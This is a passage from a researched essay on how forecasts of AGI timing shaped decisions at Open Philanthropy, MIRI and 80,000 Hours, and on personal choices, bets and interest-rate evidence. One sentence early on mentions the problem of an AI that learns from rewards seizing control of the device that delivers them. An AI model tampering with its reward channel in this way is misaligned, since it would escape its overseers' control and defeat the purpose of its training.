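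He chose twenty years because philanthropy is slow. Donors can support a new field of research for decades before it produces much, so he considered a danger that might arrive within twenty years already urgent for them. He explained that if he had thought the chance negligible, AI risk would still have been important enough to be a focus area, but Open Philanthropy would not have given it such high priority. Giving it high priority mostly meant giving it senior staff's time, which was scarcer than money. Few strategy documents explain so plainly what difference a date made.

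In his conversations with Tallinn, Karnofsky had objected that AI would change too much for early safety work to be useful. He now thought this objection much weaker if transformative AI arrived within twenty years. Conversations with researchers had helped change his mind too, by convincing him that some technical problems were worth working on however long AI took, such as how to stop an AI that learns from rewards from taking control of the device that delivers them. He also saw few competing donors, since Elon Musk, who had paid for most of an earlier round of grants, was now concentrating on OpenAI.

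Karnofsky's 10% estimate is the weak point. He noted that the median answer from leading researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, but he suspected that people answered such surveys off the cuff. He relied more on detailed discussions with three technical advisers, Amodei, Steinhardt and Olah, who were all close friends and early in their careers. He warned that they were not a representative sample. Much of the reasoning came from conversations that nobody had written down, so other people could not check the estimate, even though they could see exactly how it affected Open Philanthropy's plan.

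Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI grew from $500,000 in 2016 to $1.25 million in 2017 and $4.38 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy had given AI a higher priority partly because of its own view of the date, which complicates the question of whether money or a new date caused MIRI to expand.

After renaming itself Coefficient Giving, the funder separated planning for early dates from the rest of its AI work. It explained in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that Claire Zabel had started a team the year before to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across timelines. The funder was also looking for people to found new AI safety organisations, and still described staff time as the main limit on what it could do.

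This growth likely had other causes besides a new date. In 2025 Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by more than half. It also more than doubled the money it directed for donors other than Good Ventures, its original funder, to over $200 million. With more donors and more money, it would probably have expanded its AI work even if its staff had kept their old timelines.

### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI

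80,000 Hours announced on 20 March 2025 that it would focus its new efforts on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, gave three reasons: AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, the risks were significant, and people had done fairly little to reduce them. The organisation would explain the risks, study how to make AGI go well and help its readers find suitable jobs, while keeping its existing material on other causes.

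The change was smaller than a newcomer might infer from the announcement, because 80,000 Hours had been steering graduates towards AI safety for years. It still mattered to readers who cared about other problems. According to *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a post by a young member of the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly 80% of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI, and 80,000 Hours might stop promoting its older articles on other subjects. The writer thought the decision might be justified but objected that 80,000 Hours had not consulted its readers.

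"Plausible" is a vague word to base a strategy on, because one reader could take it to mean 10% and another 50%. People could tell whether they disagreed with Karnofsky's figure of 10%, whereas almost anyone who takes AGI seriously can agree that 2030 is plausible. The vagueness does less harm here because planning for an early date can make sense even if a later one is more likely, as in MacAskill and Taylor's calculation. 80,000 Hours could therefore have made the same decision even if it expected AGI after 2030.

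### The cases compared

| Decision | Date cited | Change made | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2013 | None | Less outreach, more mathematics | Other groups' outreach; MIRI's own skills; academic interest |
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | AI risk became a major priority | Very high stakes; few other donors; useful technical problems |
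| MIRI, 2017 | Moderately more probability of AGI before 2035 | Private research; closer ties with leading laboratories | Both changes had already begun; record donations paid for later growth |
| MIRI, 2020 | No year, but a sense of a deadline | Stopped making the 2017 research its main effort | Slow progress; difficulty of alignment |
| MIRI, 2023 | AGI soon; staff median of nine years | Policy and communication ahead of research | Less hope in technical work; a receptive public |
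| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | AGI plausible by 2030 | New work concentrated on AGI | Serious risks; little existing work |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025–26 | Transformative AI possible within a few years | A team for early dates; faster growth | More donors and more money |

The decisions of 2016 and 2017 are the best evidence that expected dates affected plans. Karnofsky stated what he would have done if he had expected a later date, and MIRI said that its own expectations had changed. In both cases the date affected how strongly or how quickly the organisation pursued something it already had other reasons to do. MIRI changed direction much more sharply in 2023, but its staff had already expected early dates for some time.

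All three organisations acted without first concluding that AGI was more likely than not within the period they named. Open Philanthropy acted on a probability of 10%, MIRI's 2017 estimate left a good chance of no AGI by 2035, and 80,000 Hours required only that AGI by 2030 be plausible. A median date inferred from such a plan will usually be earlier than the organisation's own median.

### Later forecasts in 2025, earlier ones in 2026

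80,000 Hours made its announcement shortly before the AI Futures Project published its scenario of superintelligence in 2027. Progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, and at the end of the year Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding was late 2029. If organisations had been following such forecasts closely, some organisations should have begun to act with less urgency.

MIRI did not. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. MIRI also drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building it too early, and began research on how an off switch might work. A two-year delay hardly affects the case for any of this, because an agreement between governments could take longer than that to negotiate, and MIRI believes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence,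 whether it arrives in 2027 or 2032.

Coefficient Giving's growth in the same year is also consistent with somewhat later forecasts, because a funder with one team planning for early dates and others hedging can move effort between them without redesigning its whole programme. The 2016 strategy was even less sensitive to small changes in forecasts, because a date that moves from 2027 to 2029 is still well inside a twenty-year window.

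Such robustness is hard to distinguish from a reluctance to accept good news. One reader of the 80,000 Hours announcement, untanglerfish, suggested testing the difference by having 80,000 Hours promise in advance to return to a broader range of causes if investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. Another reader worried that 80,000 Hours would lose credibility for years if AI levelled off at an impressive but not transformative level, and asked whether a separate organisation should do the AI work. A public commitment would have reduced that danger and stopped 80,000 Hours from moving the date each time AGI failed to arrive.

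In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in April and more sharply in November. Coefficient Giving had already planned to increase its funding significantly that year, so its growth was not simply a reaction to the new evidence.

The expectation of powerful AI was also spreading to other causes. That summer, Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million for work on global health and wellbeing "in an Era of Transformative AI". According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), the money was for research, policy and building a field of experts, with particular attention to poorer countries, and not for developing new AI tools. The call closed in August, three months before METR's and the AI Futures Project's most striking results, so those results cannot have prompted it.

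GiveWell kept funding global health. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and had already passed $400 million halfway through 2026. GiveWell thought the 2026 total might approach or exceed $1 billion, and Coefficient Giving raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion. When Coefficient Giving had earlier renewed that support, it expected GiveWell's recommendations to make up a little over 10% of its giving in 2026. Coefficient Giving was therefore urgently scaling up its AI safety funding while spending much more on health.

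These choices are consistent with each other. A donor who is unsure when AGI will come, or whether it will go well, can still value a programme that prevents malaria deaths this year. An early date is a stronger objection to projects that need thirty years to produce their first results.

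## Careers, savings, children and bets

An expected date matters most for choices whose benefits come years later, such as training, saving for old age or having a child. Yudkowsky co-founded an institute at 20, and by 21 he had stopped asking whether he would ever draw a pension. At that time, his range of expected dates for superintelligence ended in 2020.

Around 1998 another enthusiast, who kept a web page of links about the Singularity, guessed that the technology for it would be ready between late 2010 and late 2014. On 25 December 2010 the writer noticed that most people kept moving their dates later, and resolved not to do the same. The writer also noted that small teams of programmers had become much more productive, that free machine learning tools were widely available, and that general AI seemed to need little more than putting existing components together. In May 2020 the writer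 added that the Singularity had obviously not happened, and in December 2022 that it might now be very close. The notes show how long someone can stay attached to a date, but they are all about technology, so they don't show whether the date affected how the writer lived.

### Work and study

A parent writing on the Effective Altruism Forum describes spending two thirds of their time in San Francisco for work, while the rest of the family lives in Boston. In 2019 the parent had thirty-year timelines, and with those would probably settle in Boston even if it meant being less productive. This is good evidence that a forecast changed a decision, though it relies on one person's guess about what they would otherwise do. The arrangement is also easy to reverse if the new forecast turns out wrong.

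Leaving a profession is harder to undo. *A bet for Samo Burja* is by a machine learning engineer who had quit a well-paid job three years earlier to work on alignment, and who describes the lost income as "a bet against the universe". Burja had said on a podcast that AGI might come in 20 to 50 years but not in the next five. The engineer offered to stake $1,000 against $100 that it would come within five, which makes financial sense only for someone who puts the chance above 91%. The engineer may have been much less sure when quitting, and may have quit because the danger seemed serious whatever its date.

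In theory, an early date makes long training less worthwhile, as the five-year example showed. Researchers have measured something similar in how people respond to their own life expectancy. *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 paper by the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, collected several of these studies. Huntington's disease reduces life expectancy to about 60, and people who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. A few papers also found that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war during the Cold War saved less.

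These studies are better evidence than essays because the researchers did not depend on people volunteering their stories. The results suggest that people's beliefs about how much time they have left can change what they do. However, a genetic test is far more certain than any forecast of AI, and superintelligence might make people very rich instead of shortening their lives.

Published advice has mostly been more cautious than the engineer was. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI Practical Advice for the Worried*, told readers to consider AI when choosing a new career but not to leave their present job yet, because earlier predictions about which jobs AI would replace had been wrong. He thought disaster very likely if somebody built AGI reasonably soon, but he also considered it plausible that life would stay fairly normal for decades. His timelines were substantially longer than those of Yudkowsky,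 who would have been very surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2050. By 2025 readers were asking Mowshowitz for an update, and one of them thought that decades of fairly normal life had become much less likely.

### Saving for retirement

Mowshowitz repeats a story that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned nuclear strategy, did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough to need the money. A reader looked for a source and could not find one. More recent accounts are easier to trace but not much more informative. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* is a first-hand essay by someone who, in the summer of 2018, thought the case for AI risk sounded like science fiction. The title describes a whole workplace, but this is weak evidence that beliefs about AI are the reason, because colleagues influence one another and some people neglect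 their pensions for other reasons.

Mowshowitz advised people to keep saving most of what they otherwise would. An American who empties a retirement account early pays a 10% penalty on top of the tax due, but after a few years the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. Savers can therefore still get at their money if they become convinced that the end is near, while people who never saved have no savings to fall back on if it doesn't come.

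*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes estimating the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire, then saving that percentage of what you would normally save. Someone who would normally save 15% of their income and sees a 60% chance of no transformative AI before they retire would save 9%.

The rule treats savings as worthless if AI arrives. A small model shows how much depends on this. Suppose a person divides their income between working life and retirement, and values every doubling of spending equally in both periods. If they would normally save 15%, the best share to save is:

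s = 0.176w / (1 + 0.176w)

Here 0.176 is 15 divided by 85, and w is how much retirement savings matter on average, compared with a world without transformative AI. If w is 1, the formula gives 15%. The table gives the best share for a saver who thinks AI will probably come after retirement and for one who thinks it will probably come before.

| If transformative AI arrives before retirement | 60% chance that it does not | 20% chance that it does not |
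|---|---|---|
| Savings are useless | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| Savings matter as usual in half of cases and are useless in the rest | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Savings matter three times as much as usual in half of cases and are useless in the rest | 17.5% | 19.8% |

An earlier date is a reason to save less in the first two rows, but more in the last row. Savings could matter more if AI took most people's jobs and the gains went to those who owned shares or land. For this reason, one commenter on the post planned to buy shares in companies working on AGI. Elon Musk has instead predicted that within a decade or two AI will create such abundance that nobody will need to save for retirement. In *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*, the columnist Allison Schrager (2026) advised readers not to count on this.

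Some of Mowshowitz's readers saved less or planned to. One, aged 34, expected AGI within their lifetime and thought it would either destroy humanity or greatly raise living standards. This reader planned to save less than they had a few years earlier, think less about life after 60 and stop postponing things they had always wanted to do. They already had healthy savings and did not intend to spend them all. Another reader was eating out more and living in a slightly nicer apartment, and accepted that this might mean working longer if life was still normal in 2050.

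Other people had gone further and regretted it. Mowshowitz cites as a caution Cate Hall, who had publicly admitted that she was once far too confident about the future. He had seen others make the same mistake at the time, and another writer, Astrid Wilde, reported dozens of cases. He thought their certainty came largely from people around them who were also certain. Friends who all expect the same date may mistake hearing it from each other for independent confirmation.

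He also thought that living as though nothing came afterwards might be enjoyable for a month or perhaps a year, but would then feel empty. He recommended staying healthy and flexible, which helps in a normal future and in many strange ones.

### Having children

Mowshowitz advised nearly everyone who wanted children to have them, and would have considered an exception only for the very few people in a unique position to reduce the danger. Wise (2024), a mother of three, reached a similar view in *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She gave no date for transformative AI and worried about getting the timing wrong. She thought that even another 5, 10 or 20 years of life would be very worthwhile for her children. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans did not last much longer.

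If a short, happy life is better than no life, an early date for superintelligence is only a weak reason not to have a child. One reader of Mowshowitz's advice disagreed, and had decided against having children so as not to see them die early. People who expect AI in the same year can still choose differently if they disagree about whether it is fair to create a life that may be cut short. Wise's answer also depends on death being the worst outcome. She had not worked out what she would think if the worst outcome were a life of torture or oppression, and advised anyone undecided to consider that further.

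Wise's husband, Jeff Kaufman (2024), suggested in *Personal AI Planning* that the same forecast might be a reason to have children earlier or to hold off. Couples who mainly look forward to seeing their children grow up, and perhaps to grandchildren, have less reason to start if that may never happen. Couples who want a child in any case might prefer not to wait, partly because in a few years parents may face new choices about selecting embryos. Waiting to see what AI does is also risky, since some couples who wait ten years will no longer be able to conceive.

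Wise's daily life changed less than her picture of the future. She compared modern parents to people training a child as a blacksmith in 1750, but pointed out that this would have been sensible then, because factories took a long time to replace the old trades. Her children still go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they would not be happier at home. She tries to travel with them more, even when they miss school for it. If AI turns out to be fifty years away, they will have missed only a few lessons. She also tries to do more things that are fun for them.

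Parents who read such essays and change nothing seldom write about it. In October 2025 *New York* magazine ran Wallace's *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (2025), which opens with Wise. Articles like this mostly feature people with something unusual to report, so readers cannot tell how common such people are. To find out, a survey would have to ask a representative group when they expect superintelligence and about their savings, then ask the same people again after their expected dates had changed.

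### Betting on the end of the world

Bets may avoid this weakness, because people lose money if they exaggerate, but nobody could collect winnings after the end of the world. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with the wrong goals has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth by then.

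Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Caplan therefore saw the bet mainly as a prediction that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In the comments, his fellow economist Scott Sumner asked how the arrangement differed from any other loan. It differs very little, because a bank doesn't get its money back either if everyone dies. So a person who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate is better off doing that, however likely they think the end of the world is.

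Yudkowsky also warned readers not to take the bet as a strong statement of belief. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one of them against AlphaGo, while Caplan had won all of his. He joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to keep the world from ending. He conceded that people might draw conclusions from his choice of date, since surviving until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

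Later versions had worse terms for the pessimist. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a donor who favoured animal welfare, paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that Greg Colbourn supports. Colbourn must pay back twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. This is equivalent to borrowing at about 21% a year above inflation. Grilo (2024) reports in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that Colbourn expected AGI within five years and thought it about 90% likely to lead to doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. He calculated that the bet would return more than the stock market if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the promised money, so his main risk was that Colbourn would not pay.

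Commenters told Colbourn that he could borrow the money for less. He replied that he had no stable income and could not get a bank loan, but that his main reason for betting was publicity. He hoped the bet would persuade others to take the danger seriously, and thought the money would do more than twice as much good in 2024 as in 2028. He had also accepted an earlier deadline than he liked to get the bet agreed. So although the bet is good evidence that he was worried, it does little to show that he expected the world to end by 2027.

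In 2026 Colbourn made a similar bet with Caplan. He took $250 and promised to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) wrote that he had never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, though he thought they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Mowshowitz had already answered this in 2023. He argued that anyone who means to repay a loan due in 2033 must keep enough money to do so in case 2033 arrives as normal, and so gains little from borrowing. In his view, heavy debt makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain of an early date and has a very good use for the money.

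### Bets on progress

A bet is more informative if both sides can expect to be alive and able to collect. In 2022 *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, by Barnett and Besiroglu, challenged a claim that there was more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They offered to bet on milestones, including scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and two people accepted. By early November, before ChatGPT appeared, Barnett thought he would probably lose. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

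Barnett conceded before he had formally lost, and by then thought he could win only on a technicality. So both men had changed their minds about how fast AI was progressing, at some cost to themselves. But losing the bet did not commit Barnett to the view that dangerous AI would arrive by 2029, because the milestones were much easier than AGI and he had written publicly about their weaknesses.

Other bets are weaker evidence of what the bettors believe. Kokotajlo took $1,000 from someone and agreed to repay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. Even if he expected to lose, he might have welcomed the money as a loan for five years or more at less than 2% a year above inflation.

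Karnofsky's bet with Caplan is easier to interpret. As Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy in any year through 2044 is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 size. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Growing fourfold in twenty years would take an average of 7.2% a year. Karnofsky gains on average if the combined chance of the two extremes is above one in six. Neither man has to name the year AI becomes transformative or say whether it will be good for people, which suited Karnofsky because he was undecided on the second question.

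### What interest rates imply

Private bets involve few people and small sums. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the bond market was in effect taking a position on AI with trillions of dollars. Their argument starts from a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + σg

The real interest rate r rises with people's impatience ρ, which includes their chance of dying, and with the growth g that they expect. σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending to spending little now and much more later. People who expect to be rich or dead in ten years have little reason to save today. If many people save less for these reasons, there is less money to lend and interest rates rise. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

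At the end of 2022, the US government was paying 1.6% above inflation on its 30-year bonds. Chow and colleagues calculated how much higher the rate should have been if investors shared various forecasts of transformative AI.

| Chance of transformative AI | Effect on the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | +0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | +1.1 |
| 45% by 2043, close to Cotra's 2022 forecast | +3 |
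| 50% by 2032 | +6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | +13 |

Whether the AI was safe made little difference to the predicted rate, which rose only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance of disaster went from 0 to 100%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong, in which case people who expected it soon could borrow cheaply or bet that rates would rise. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had written that he was betting against 30-year government bonds.

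The calculation is much stronger evidence against confident early dates than against moderate ones. Real rates rose by two percentage points during 2022 alone, which the three economists attributed mainly to inflation, war and central banks. An effect of half a point could easily go unnoticed among movements of that size. Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority on the basis of a 10% chance within twenty years, so investors could have shared that estimate without anyone being able to tell from bond prices.

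*No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that well-informed investors have no reason to correct interest rates. An investor who bets on rising rates profits only if they rise some time before AI makes money worthless, which requires many other people to change their minds first. The investor could spend more instead, but no individual can spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings. On this view, interest rates reflect the opinions of prosperous savers more than those of experts. A reader of Chow and colleagues' *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* similarly argued that no analyst earns anything by finding out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

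Carl Shulman, who had questioned Legg's narrow range in 2009, disagreed in the comments on the forum reply. He knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it, but through shares in AI companies, where returns were better. They also liked cheap 30-year mortgages. They thought property might still matter after AGI, so they had a use for their profits. Shulman agreed that interest rates were a poor guide. But from talking to investors, he thought that most of the money in the bond market belonged to people who did not expect AGI soon. This supports the economists' conclusion about market expectations more directly than their own argument did.

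Expecting AI might even make people save more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world in which AI does people's work and the wealthy control most of the AI. People save heavily to secure a larger share, but because everyone does so, the shares stay the same. Interest rates still rise in this model, but people don't spend as though the future had stopped mattering. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI produced goods that nobody can buy today, such as much longer lives, people might want to save for them even if they expected to be richer.

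In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked for the effect directly by examining US bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for AGI earlier. Investors therefore seem to react to news about AI, but in the opposite direction from what the simple argument predicts.

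Investors may have come to expect less growth in spending, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. They may also think that the gains will go to wealthy people, who save much of what they earn. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig doubt that falling yields are bad news for AI optimists. They propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi could not determine which explanation was right, so for now a low interest rate is weak evidence that superintelligence will arrive late.

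Rates have since risen. In March 2026 Halperin said the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, still nothing like what he would expect if markets agreed with people in San Francisco (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). The rate reached 2.973% at an auction in August, the highest since October 2001 (Enna, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). If AI had caused the whole rise since the end of 2022, the economists' model would imply roughly a one in four chance of transformative AI within two decades.

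It probably caused much less. UBS's *Navigating higher long-end yields* attributes the recent increase in long-term interest rates to government deficits, fear of inflation and heavy borrowing by companies that build data centres, during a war between the United States and Iran. The borrowing for data centres is an effect of AI, but it would raise rates even if no bond buyer expected superintelligence to kill them or make them very rich.
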